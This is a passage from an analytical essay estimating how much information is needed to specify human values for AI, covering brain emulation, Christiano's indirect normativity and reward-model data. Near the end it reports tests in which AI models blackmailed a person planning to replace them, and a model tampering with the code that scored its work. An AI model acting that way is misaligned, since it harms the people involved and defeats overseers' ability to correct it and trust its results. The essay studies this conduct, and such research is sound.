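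Supporters can reply that a language model learns from what people write, while an emulation would preserve the causes of what they do. The diary example and the money games support this. An emulation should also do better in situations that no text describes, and those are the situations where a powerful AI would most need to know what people want.

This is a good reply to someone who proposes to rely on language models alone. It is weaker against interviews and experiments, because a living person already has perfect fidelity. At $40,000 an hour, a two-hour interview like Park and colleagues' would cost $80,000 instead of $60, on top of the billions spent on scanning, and could at best produce the answers the person would have given.

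A copy is worth the extra money only for experiments that can't be done on a living person. Researchers could ask it the same question a hundred times, restoring its earlier state each time so that it never remembered answering before. They could change one fact about its situation and see whether its choice changed, or record every neuron while it decided, which no technique allows in a living brain. These experiments would separate influences on a decision that always occur together in ordinary life, but they would also mean repeatedly restarting what might be a conscious person.

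A copy could also outlive the original and think about its values for much longer. At the essay's prices, a century of thought at five times normal speed would take 20 years and cost $7 billion. The author considers this the hardest use of emulation to get right, because after decades nobody could check whether the copy still thought as the original would have. The author deliberately limits the essay to the period in which advanced AI first appears, and sets aside the use of emulations as a long-term standard for human values. The essay makes a strong case against relying on emulation soon, but it doesn't show that a copy would be useless to a society that could wait.

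### What to ask it

In a finished emulation, the person's values would be spread through a few petabytes of connections rather than listed separately. They would be mixed with other things the person had learned, such as geography and how to ride a bicycle. The emulation's size is therefore a very loose upper limit on the information in somebody's values. That size is about 16 million times Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers.

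Asking the copy about its values would be no more reliable than asking the original person. A copy of one of the men in the photograph experiments would explain just as readily why it had chosen a face it had rejected. Hibbard's acting agent could use emulations to rate possible futures, which would avoid the errors of a less faithful model but require enormous computing power. If the equivalent of 40 million H100s could run 2,000 emulations at once, giving emulations of eight billion people one hour each to look at a single future would take about 450 years.

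Some proposals use an emulated person only to define the goal, so nobody has to run the emulation. If researchers do run it, they could try to infer the person's values from what the copy does. They could return the copy of the man who missed his train to the platform a thousand times, with the train leaving earlier, later or not at all. But Mindermann and Armstrong's result would still apply, because it holds even for a learner that knows all of his behaviour.

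Recordings of his neurons could show which considerations affected his decision and in what order, but researchers would again have to assume which activity counts as a wish. They might start with the activity that occurs when he says he wants something, but then they would be relying on the statements they were hoping to check.

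## Defining values through a simulated person

An AI could take as its goal whatever a copy of a person would decide after careful thought, even if nobody ever runs the copy. In the best-known proposal of this kind, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines giving a mathematical model of one person's brain vast amounts of time and computing power. The AI's goal is whatever the modelled person would eventually decide it should be. Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

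In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI. The goal's definition can be fairly short, but evaluating it exactly could take more computation than the universe can supply, so an AI would have to predict the answer by other means.

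### A goal that nobody has to compute

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the steps. Researchers collect high-resolution data, D, about a real person. M(D) is the simplest system that would match the data. An imaginary environment, E, gives this virtual person a large amount of computing power and the ability to make copies of himself, and he reports what he values. The AI's goal is then

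U = E(M(D)).

U is defined through a person because nobody can write it down directly. *Indirect decision theory* also defines utility through a person, but does so in words. The utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The author's preferences probably have no simple description, and even if one existed, the author wouldn't know it.

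*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. A standard formula, x / ln x, still estimates that number to within about one part in 10^30. An AI might similarly estimate U without simulating anybody.

One commenter thought it was superficial to hand the problem to many simulated people on hardware that doesn't exist, and compared this to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon to work on it. Another replied that the AI needs only to reason about what the simulation would probably produce, so it could start with this goal on weak hardware. That answers the hardware objection, but the approach then depends on the AI's ability to predict the result.

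### Picking out the person

Christiano's original method starts with a recording of what somebody perceived and did, and takes the simplest model that would have behaved the same way. He mentions in his answer to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?* that Bostrom calls this the "crypt".

The recording would have to be long, because a program that stored a compressed list of the person's recorded actions, and did nothing afterwards, would also reproduce it. The model of the person would be chosen over that program only if it were shorter than the list. If people act at about 10 bits per second and the model needs 10^9 bits, Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, the recording must last at least 10^8 seconds, or about five and a half years of 14-hour days. A two-petabyte model of every synapse would require about 50 million years of continuous recording, so researchers would need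 a brain scan as well.

This method saves the work of finding the model, but it doesn't save any bits. The definition has to include the recording, which contains more information than the model it picks out.

Some people thought that minds were too fragile to specify in this way, because a slightly wrong simulation would soon make bad predictions. Christiano replied in the same answer that this fragility should make a person easier to specify, since observations would quickly rule out the wrong models. He noted that flipping random bits in a computer would also break it, but that doesn't make a computer hard to predict unless someone expects the bits to flip.

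His reply works for errors that affect the recorded behaviour. But an error in the rules for how a brain slowly changes might have no visible effect over five years and a large effect after centuries of thought.

### Writing down a brain or pointing to one

A much shorter definition could give the brain's location instead of describing the brain itself. It would use a program that simulates the whole universe from the beginning, and pick out one brain by its position in the observable universe, to the nearest ten centimetres or so, and the time since the Big Bang, to the nearest second. By a rough calculation, the position takes 278 bits and the time takes 59, or 42 bytes in total.

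The program also needs instructions for translating between particles and a person's experience, which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls "bridge rules". They convert the state of the universe into what an agent observes, such as the pixels in a camera, and the agent's actions back into physical events. These rules make the description considerably longer. The table includes a megabyte for them and only a few thousand bits for the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody knows the true values.

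The computation estimates are also rough. They are based on the same assumptions as the simulation of a human body grown from its genome, and on a figure of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

| Description of one person | Bits | Computation to recover the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Position of every atom in the brain | 10^28 | Almost none |
| Every synapse, at 100 bits each | 1.6 × 10^16 | Almost none |
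| Genome and lifetime memories | 7 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^53 FLOP |
| Laws of physics, location and bridge rules | 8 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^114 FLOP |

The genome row leaves out the information needed to give the grown brain the right memories. Even so, each shorter description takes far more computation to unpack. The last one is two billion times shorter than the list of synapses, but unpacking it would require simulating every atom in the universe, including the computer's own, which no computer inside the universe could do.

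The last row also assumes that the laws of physics determine everything that happens. If the laws give only probabilities, the program needs roughly one more bit for every fifty-fifty event that had to go a certain way for this person to exist and behave as recorded. If there were more than 10^16 such events, writing down the synapses would take fewer bits.

### What the shortest program might contain

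These sizes are a problem for any method that automatically picks the simplest program. Christiano (2011) pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist essentially of that description. The program would reproduce the recording perfectly, but it wouldn't model the person separately from their environment. Researchers therefore couldn't use it to simulate the person in a different environment, such as a quiet room with centuries to think.

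Penalizing programs for their running time might exclude the universe, but a mild penalty would be too small. One common method adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations to a program's length. For 4 × 10^114 operations, this adds only about 381 bits to a length of 8 million. A fixed limit of 10^40 operations would work better. It would exclude the universe but still allow a detailed emulation, since even the basic program for one needs only about 4 × 10^26 operations per simulated year.

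A fixed limit might still let through a program that contains an agent other than the person. Christiano considered an agent with far greater resources that is simulating the person. It could predict what the person will say and, if it could also alter the person's surroundings, control the result without the person realising. A short program describing this agent and its simulation might match the recording exactly. Once the imaginary deliberation began, the agent could steer it towards its own goal.

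A longer recording might not expose the agent, which could wait until the recording ended before interfering. The same difficulty arises with Mindermann and Armstrong's useless explanations of behaviour, which predict everything a person does just as well as the correct explanation does. Nobody knows whether a program like this would be shorter than a genuine model of the person, so it is hard to say how serious the danger is.

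The person could also influence the result deliberately. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, agents choose as though they also controlled other people's accurate predictions of their choice. Somebody who reasoned like this, and knew that the recording would define an AI's goal, might behave differently while being recorded. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity might deal with some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

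He later called the boxed person mostly superseded, and said that the box had never really been necessary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, has since studied how to point to an object inside a model of the world. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a simple simulated world, a grid of cells where small patterns called gliders move. ARC looks for the reason certain outputs of a model are correlated, and uses it to identify the glider. The same approach should work for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum physics. If it also worked for people, researchers could separate the person from the rest of the simulated universe, which would help with the problem of the missing slot.

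### Centuries of thought

Even a perfect model of a person might reach bad conclusions. One commenter asked how anybody could know that a reasonably intelligent person is clever enough for the task, given that a village fool presumably isn't. Christiano later worried that people in a situation so unlike real life might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. A mind left alone for centuries, or surrounded only by its own copies, would be living very differently from any ordinary person.

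*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that choices about how to simulate a person would also be choices about ethics. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But people's capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes them care about others. A compromise would be to let the simulated person get hungry but not decide anything until he had eaten. The author also thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so it might matter whether the simulated person can do those things.

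Someone must also decide how long the deliberation lasts. The essay objects that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong, which humans have thought about for thousands of years, with a question about running time, about which nobody has useful intuitions. Christiano proposes letting the deliberation continue until its conclusions have more or less stopped changing. The essay accepts that the conclusions could settle in this way but says this may depend on the rest of the design, such as whether the environment includes periodic stressful events.

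The virtual person's conclusions could be stable and still be wrong. The essay compares him to a traveller looking for the highest point in a landscape of possible goals, who might stop on a smaller hill because every nearby change looks worse. The best goal might instead stand out so clearly that any traveller would eventually notice it. The author doesn't think this is certain enough to risk the future on, because a powerful AI that maximised a nearly right goal might produce a very different world from one that maximised the right one.

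Readers also disagree about how much moral philosophy the proposal assumes. A commenter in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Christiano's design because it was more agnostic about the foundations of ethics than the one in the talk. The critical essay says it assumes consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its results. Both descriptions seem fair, because the virtual person may reach any moral view but has to express it as something for an AI to maximise.

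The choice of person would be extremely controversial, so the essay favors Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people in general would agree on if they knew more and had thought for longer. In a definition that points into a simulated world, including everyone would require very little extra information. Selecting one living person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, and using all of them removes the need for that selection. The program that combined their conclusions would take more bits, as would a separate recording of each person.

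### Whether an AI could work out the answer

Exact evaluation is infeasible. Finding the simplest model with certainty would require ruling out every shorter program, and there are about 2^(10^9) programs shorter than a billion bits. Without a limit on how long each program may run, the task is impossible even in principle, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. The deliberation also requires a great deal of computation. Even if computers could run 2,000 detailed emulations at once, giving a million copies of one person a million years each would take 500 million years.

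Christiano hoped that an AI wouldn't need any of this. People can already reason about what the virtual person would decide, so an AI as intelligent as people should be able to do the same, as long as it recognises what the definition describes. It could then learn more by watching real people or asking them. In *What is paul-boxing?* he says the description of a mind should only give an indirect instruction, such as to do whatever people want and ask them when the time comes. He considers this target much less fragile than a detailed account of human values.

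This is plausible for coarse questions. An AI wouldn't need a million simulated years to predict that almost anybody would object to human extinction. It is less plausible for questions on which thoughtful people still disagree, such as how to weigh animals' interests against humans'. The comparison with prime numbers fails here because mathematicians have a theorem that bounds the error in their estimate, and nobody has a similar theorem about where a person's moral thinking will end up.

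An AI might also try to compute the answer more accurately, and one commenter warned that it could consume the universe to get the computing power. The AI would have a reason not to do this if it had already predicted that the virtual person would object, so it would need to get that prediction right before becoming powerful.

Another commenter worried that an AI could manipulate the answer. If the virtual person thought about what the AI would do with each possible goal, the AI's policy would affect his decision, and he might settle on a goal that is easy to achieve. Somebody replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI and shouldn't run a copy of it. But the virtual researchers might need to reason about the AI to choose a safe goal, and might decide to relax the rule once they understood the theory.

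The post *an argument against indirect normativity* raises a related objection but withholds the details because the forum had banned the subject. It says that Christiano agreed the objection was serious. Several replies concern blackmail, in which another agent uses threats to influence an AI's decisions. One participant answered that the virtual researchers could notice any problem people can notice now, and could refuse to bargain until they were ready. Another thought the objection too speculative to be the proposal's biggest weakness.

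Christiano came to doubt that an AI capable of gaining power would necessarily be able to reason about such an abstract definition. In a later version, he defined utility through the judgements of people living in the real world under an AI's protection. Each person can pass the decision to a slightly later, better-informed person. The AI would only have to predict people similar to those it already knows, and what would happen to them. An AI seeking power should be able to do this anyway.

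A critic replied that the later people might live in improbable futures that the AI had no practice in predicting. Christiano also noted that people in one of these futures might realise their AI had made a serious mistake long ago, but if they reported it, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist. They might therefore say they were happy with how things had turned out, and he wasn't sure how to prevent that.

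## Human values in a trained language model

Christiano's proposals need an AI that can predict what people would decide. Language models can already do some of this, because developers pretrain them on a large share of what people have written. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word fragment, and it can't predict an argument about loyalty or revenge very well unless it represents some of what the people in it want. Given such a model, the remaining question is how many more bits it takes to select human values from everything the model already represents. This number is the description length of values conditional on the model.

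Developers supply many of those bits as comparisons, in which a person judges which of two answers is better. One of the largest collections holds at most five megabytes of these judgments, and a model trained on about 36 kilobytes of them beat the best earlier open model. These are the bits needed to predict how people judge a chatbot's answers, but it is much less clear that they identify people's values, or that a model which has them will act on them.

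### From terabytes of text to kilobytes of verdicts

Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 144 terabytes of text at four bytes a token. The version with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it has room for only one bit for every 18,000 bits of its training text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a much larger open model, Kimi K2, the same year. It has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each.

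A pretrained model can continue the words of a kind nurse or a con man, so developers train it further towards answers that people prefer. They often begin by building a reward model, which is a language model that gives each answer a score, r. The scores predict that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

and training adjusts them to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

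Each verdict carries at most one bit. The answers take up far more space, but the sender can leave them out if the receiver has the same language model. Both can then generate identical pairs of answers from the same random seed, so the sender only has to transmit the verdicts.

Counting pairs can also overestimate the information in them. For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but contains only about 18.5 bits (log2(9!)), because most of the pairs follow from the others.

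Later collections are far larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took 15 million pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Some researchers still use small collections. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on about 109,000 pairs from four public sets and trains on 55,000 of them.

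Developers can also describe in words the behaviour they want. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has about 23,000 words, or 138 kilobytes at six bytes a word.

| Material | Amount | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3's training text | 36 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 1 TB | 8 × 10^12 |
| Weights of a model with 8 billion parameters | 8 GB | 6.4 × 10^10 |
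| Verdicts collected by Liu and colleagues | 40 million | at most 4 × 10^7 |
| Verdicts collected by Wang and colleagues | 15 million | at most 1.5 × 10^7 |
| Anthropic's constitution, as plain text | 23,000 words | 1.1 × 10^6 |
| InstructGPT's rankings | 33,000 | at most 1.5 × 10^5 to 6 × 10^5 |
| Verdicts in the pool for *RightDiff* | 109,000 | at most 1.1 × 10^5 |

Most verdicts carry less than a bit, because people are careless or undecided. If a verdict has an 80% chance of matching what the person would conclude after more thought, it carries about 0.28 bits. At that rate, the 40 million verdicts would carry about 1.4 megabytes of information instead of 5.

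An annotator's written reasons can carry more information than the choice between two answers alone. One of the datasets behind *RightDiff* includes explanations by the professional annotators who judged the answers. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter, a twenty-word explanation holds around a hundred bits. Many of those bits describe the answers or the annotator's style, but a sentence such as "the first answer invents a source" also gives the model the reason the second answer won.

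### What more comparisons add

Liu and colleagues tested whether the number of comparisons matters more than their quality, using an early version of their collection with 16 million pairs. Training on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model, whereas training on checked pairs kept improving it.

People checked only a small part of the data. Language models judged much of the rest, given similar human-checked examples, and the reward model's mistakes determined which kinds of answer pairs to examine next. In a smaller test, the starting model scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, while checks by annotators who also had guidelines, search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1.

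After training on about 290,000 checked pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the previous best open one, which had 70 billion. Those pairs contain the 36 kilobytes of verdicts mentioned above. That figure somewhat understates the information used, because the reward model started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained on human preferences, and choosing which pairs to keep also drew on many other judgements.

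Wang and colleagues varied both the amount of data and the size of the model, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used three kinds of test:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contained a planted error or wandered off the topic, every model improved steadily with more data.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest didn't learn to generalise at all.
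- On tests of taste, where people or GPT-4 had simply chosen the answer they preferred, more data didn't help a model of any size.

The last result matters most for learning values. Style seems to explain part of it. As training went on, the models relied less on an answer's length, but many of the people who judged the test answers liked long ones. After correcting for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help. People also disagree about what makes an answer good, so no single score can match everyone's judgment.

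Better data may get around some of this. Liu and colleagues' best model was right 79.8% of the time on a test of ordinary users' preferences, compared with 64.2% for the strongest earlier open model. This isn't a controlled comparison with the forum votes, because the data and the starting models both differed.

Reward models may need to learn little from the comparisons they are trained on. Wang and colleagues trained one on 800,000 comparisons from all of StackExchange and another on comparisons from its mathematics board only. The two predicted ordinary users' preferences about equally well, with accuracies of 62.8% and 62.9%. Comparisons of mathematics answers contain little information about humour or tact, so training presumably selected a general idea of a good answer that the model had acquired in pretraining. Both accuracies are low, however, since guessing would score 50%.

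Written criteria further reduce the number of verdicts needed for training. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria for each comparison, and another, the judge, uses the list to choose the better answer. The judge improved sharply between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then levelled off, even with 20,000. At one verdict, or one bit, per sample, 3,000 samples contain 375 bytes of verdicts. The criteria contain additional information, but the model that writes them also needed little training. The average score was 85.6 when that model was trained on 1,000 samples and 86.0 when it was trained on 12,000.

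### The square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a mathematical account of why returns diminish. Suppose that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and a budget, K, for how far the trained model's answers may move away from the original model's. Picking the best of a hundred answers, for example, uses a budget of about 3.6. The average improvement in true quality can't exceed

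σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 1 and an ample budget, 3,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by about a quarter. Doubling the limit from 5.2 would take more than 10^22 comparisons. The formula also explains why optimizing a model harder against the reward model eventually stops working. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support further improvement, and the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

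The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Human preferences have more structure than that. But when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A reward model with 70 billion parameters judged the comparisons, so the experiment shows how small models learn a large model's preferences, and people's judgments may be harder to learn.

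Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is also a poor guide to how well a judge trains another model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. The reference was a larger model trained on Reddit votes, which matched 79% of the votes left out of its training.

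Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often, at every size, than judges that answered immediately. At 4 billion parameters, training raised the reasoning judges' agreement from 60% to 83%. But when the researchers used the judges to train models that write stories, the judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, a writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on a chess-style scale, then fell to 501 as training continued. A similar writer trained by a judge that answered immediately reached 961.

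Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer they were training. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in their results. The final ratings also came from a model instead of human readers. Still, the result suggests that the 36-kilobyte message, though long enough to predict verdicts on existing answers, may be too short to guide a model that keeps producing new ones.

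### A hundred directions

If people's preferences vary in only a few ways, a short message could describe them to a model that has already learned those ways. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for these kinds of variation in 550,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. A language model represents each answer as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smaller model they used. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis then found the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

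Each direction can serve as a simple reward model that scores an answer by how far it lies along that direction. The leading direction alone was right 73.5% of the time on a general benchmark, compared with 73.3% for a scoring layer trained on the same comparisons in the usual way. In a larger model, the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%. The analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction people prefer, so each direction needs one more bit to specify its sign.

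Other directions matched particular tastes. In the smaller model, the tenth direction predicted humour preferences with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69% for the trained scoring layer. Luo and colleagues chose the best of a hundred directions after seeing the test results, which inflates such figures. In a more convincing experiment, they used five example comparisons from a category, such as humour or scientific rigour, to set the weight of each of the hundred directions. Average accuracy across five categories rose from 71.4% to 90%. The verdicts in five comparisons contain at most five bits of information, although the examples also provide information about the kind of question in the test.

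A hundred random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8% in that model, so much of the improvement came from having many features to weight, and less from any special connection between the principal components and human preferences. But in the larger model, random directions did slightly worse than the trained layer, and the principal components did much better.

Performance stopped improving beyond about a hundred directions. That is few compared with 2,048, but ten times as many as in the simple case used to calculate how many demonstrations a learner needs. Comparisons about ordinary chat depended mainly on the first few directions, while those about safety, the subject that matters most for alignment, drew fairly evenly on all hundred and were among the hardest to compress.

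Storing a hundred directions at 16 bits per number takes about 410 kilobytes. One person's weights on those directions would take another 200 bytes. Both figures depend on the receiver having the same language model, since the directions would be meaningless in any other model.

### Four components

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* also cites a more extreme result. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared a one-billion-parameter Llama model before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. Chaudhury ran both versions on 80 pairs of answers that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, then copied the internal activity of one layer from the trained version into the original. If the original then favoured the preferred answers more strongly, that layer must have carried some of the effect of training.

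The middle layers had the largest effect. Chaudhury then reduced the activity of one middle layer to its four main components before copying it. The average effect was 161.6, slightly more than the 160.3 produced by copying everything.

The paper gives two very different figures for how much of the activity the four components contain. The text gives about 15% of the variation, but a table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. The result is surprising if 15% is right, because a small part of the activity then produces the whole effect. If the components contain 98.6% of the variation, they are nearly a complete copy of the activity, and we would expect them to work as well as they did.

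The trained model also had to recalculate the strength of the four components for each piece of text, so the experiment doesn't show that giving an untrained model four fixed numbers would produce the same behaviour. Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of small models and part of one dataset may not be typical.

### The concept behind the direction

The objection about elephants would apply even to a perfect version of either study. The direction relies on a concept of goodness that the rest of the network already contains, and counting directions doesn't measure how long a description of that concept would be.

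The commenter who had raised the evidence about directions accepted this in the discussion under *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, but replied that the concept can't be enormous. It must be stored somewhere in the weights that the direction activates, and some models with a decent idea of goodness have only 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the concept and everything else such a model has learned fit in 8 gigabytes. The commenter suggested measuring what fraction of the weights deals with goodness to get close to the concept's real size.

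This is a good argument, and the limit may be lower still. The smallest reward model that Liu and colleagues trained has 600 million parameters, or 600 megabytes at one byte each. It averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly more than the 70.4 they report for GPT-4o, a much more capable general model. Their 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 79.3. Both models are within Dearnaley's range of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes.

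However, the limit applies only to the model's own concept of goodness, and a more accurate concept could be larger. A small model's concept may be good enough to rank answers about cooking or tax but still go wrong on questions that nobody has faced before.

It would also be difficult in principle to measure what fraction of a model's weights encode human values. A model needs information about babies, cars and heat to recognise that leaving a baby in a hot car is wrong. Removing that information would damage its judgement, but counting all such information as part of human values would make them nearly as large as the whole model. Conditional description length takes factual knowledge as given and doesn't count it, which is why the remaining description can be so short.

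### Whether the pointer is cheap

In an online discussion of Nayebi's theorem about the resources needed to agree on many objectives, one participant suggested that pretraining could supply most of them. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, but if a model could work out nearly all of them from its training text, developers would only need to give it a pointer to the right part of what it had learned. Another participant replied that the theorem still applies, because a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, and the model must have distinguished those possibilities during pretraining, which itself requires bits. The first participant agreed but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since a training set of 30 trillion tokens contains about 10^15 bits, more than the model can store.

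The second participant is right about the total, as the chain rule implies. A library's catalogue number is short only because the library already exists. But developers pretrain models for commercial reasons, on text that people wrote for other purposes, so anyone working on alignment gets the bits learned in pretraining at almost no extra cost. Dearnaley leaves them out of his estimate for the same reason. People also discuss values constantly, so a model has plenty of material to learn them from.

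Pointing to values inside a trained model with little information is useful only if the pointer picks out the right thing. In another discussion, someone asked why values should be harder to point to than any other complicated thing a model has learned. Another participant replied that there is nothing to check the answer against, because values are states of people's minds, whereas anyone can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them. The questioner answered that children learn values from examples, and that values can't be very deeply built in, since people have been raised to be both Jains, who avoid harming any living thing, and Mongol conquerors. The questioner concluded that a large set of human judgements should be enough. The other participant objected that this would capture only what people say about their values, and that people wouldn't want an AI to run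 the future by seeking their approval.

The data on style give an example of a pointer that starts in the wrong place. Early in training, the reward model built by Wang and colleagues was right 82% of the time when people had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% when they had chosen the shorter one. It had apparently learned to prefer longer answers. More comparisons gradually corrected this, because in some of them people had chosen the shorter answer.

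Ordinary comparisons cannot correct a model that has learned to pick whatever looks good to the person judging, however many are collected. Each comparison records which answer looked better to that person, so the data fits picking answers that look good at least as well as it fits picking answers that really are good. The information that distinguishes the two has to come from another source, as it does with Mindermann and Armstrong's useless explanations of behaviour.

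Researchers rarely address this gap directly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model compresses many kinds of preference into one number. People's preferences also shift as they label a long series of examples, but the usual method treats each verdict as independent.

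Ahmed and colleagues also worry that researchers are replacing human annotators with language models. A model's verdicts can't contain any information about people that the model hadn't already learned. They can make its existing knowledge easier for another model to use, but they can't correct a mistake that the model shares with its training data.

A constitution can supply some of the missing bits. At one bit per letter, Anthropic's contains about 140,000 bits, roughly as many as the 109,000 verdicts in the *RightDiff* pool. Developers can use it to instruct a model to answer honestly even when the reader would prefer flattery, which readers' verdicts would never teach it. The model still has to interpret "honest" correctly, so the constitution is a pointer too, and developers need some way to check how the model interprets it.

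### Knowing and acting

Language models have also changed an older argument about the complexity of value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had considered it hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as well as people do. By 2023, anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement close to that of an ordinary thoughtful person. Barnett concluded that this part of alignment had turned out easier than they expected, because people now had such a function in a form they could inspect and use before any superintelligence existed. He did not claim they had predicted that a highly intelligent AI would fail to understand people.

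Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought knowledge was the hard part, since a sufficiently capable AI would learn what humans value in order to predict human behavior. He had been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. The complexity of values matters because it means developers have to transfer something more complicated than a single bit.

Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, but the evidence about pointers weakens the last step of his reply. If a model's goals can refer to a concept that it already has, developers only need to connect the two, rather than transfer the whole concept. The complexity of the concept may have little effect on how hard that is. Barnett's argument also has a weakness, because a function that agrees with people about ordinary outcomes could fail when a powerful system searches for the outcome that the function scores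 highest. The story-writing experiment shows this failure on a small scale.

Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the ambition, rivalry and deceit in human text as well as the kindness, without favouring the better traits. This is one reason participants in the discussion about alien zookeepers expected that getting a model to care would be harder than getting it to know what humans value.

Tests by developers show that a model can identify an action as wrong and still take it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. When the emails revealed that the person planning to replace a model was having an affair, the model often resorted to blackmail. Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. Direct instructions against such behavior made blackmail less common but didn't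 stop it. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Models have also cheated on less dramatic tasks. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training wrote in its reasoning that it would get around a programming test, and then did so. In the same year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found OpenAI's o3 tampering with the code that scored its work. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this, and it answered no each time.

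An instruction not to blackmail anyone takes at most a few hundred bits. The models in Anthropic's test had received that instruction, and many could explain its purpose.

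## The estimates compared, and what moves them

The few hundred bits in that instruction and the zettabytes in a brain scan are attempts to describe very different things. The table lists the eight main cases, with a dash where nobody has given a figure. The computation entries for the genome, the film and the language model are rough calculations, not figures from the people who proposed those methods.

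| Estimate | What is to be learned | Description length | Data | Storage | Computation | Taken as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | The inborn machinery behind values | 775 MB, or 10 GB with crops and climate | The same files | 775 MB to 10 GB | 4 × 10^53 FLOP for one person | Reading values off a simulated society |
| Library | How to look after people acceptably | 100 MB to 1 TB | The same books | 100 MB to 1 TB | – | Language, and a model of human reactions |
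| Model of every person | How people would rate possible futures | – | About 10^9 bits per person | 1 exabyte, or up to 800 zettabytes | – | Conversation, and a model of society |
| Filmed lives | What 1,000 volunteers do next | – | 77 PB | 77 PB | 5.5 × 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Perception, and imitation that holds up in new situations |
| Demonstrations | How much weight somebody gives to each feature | 5,000 bits for 1,000 weights | 19,000 to 21 billion demonstrations | – | – | Features for everything that matters, and how well people choose |
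| Brain emulation | The causes of one person's behaviour | At most 2 PB | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images | 3.5 PB while running | 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP per simulated year | How neurons behave and change |
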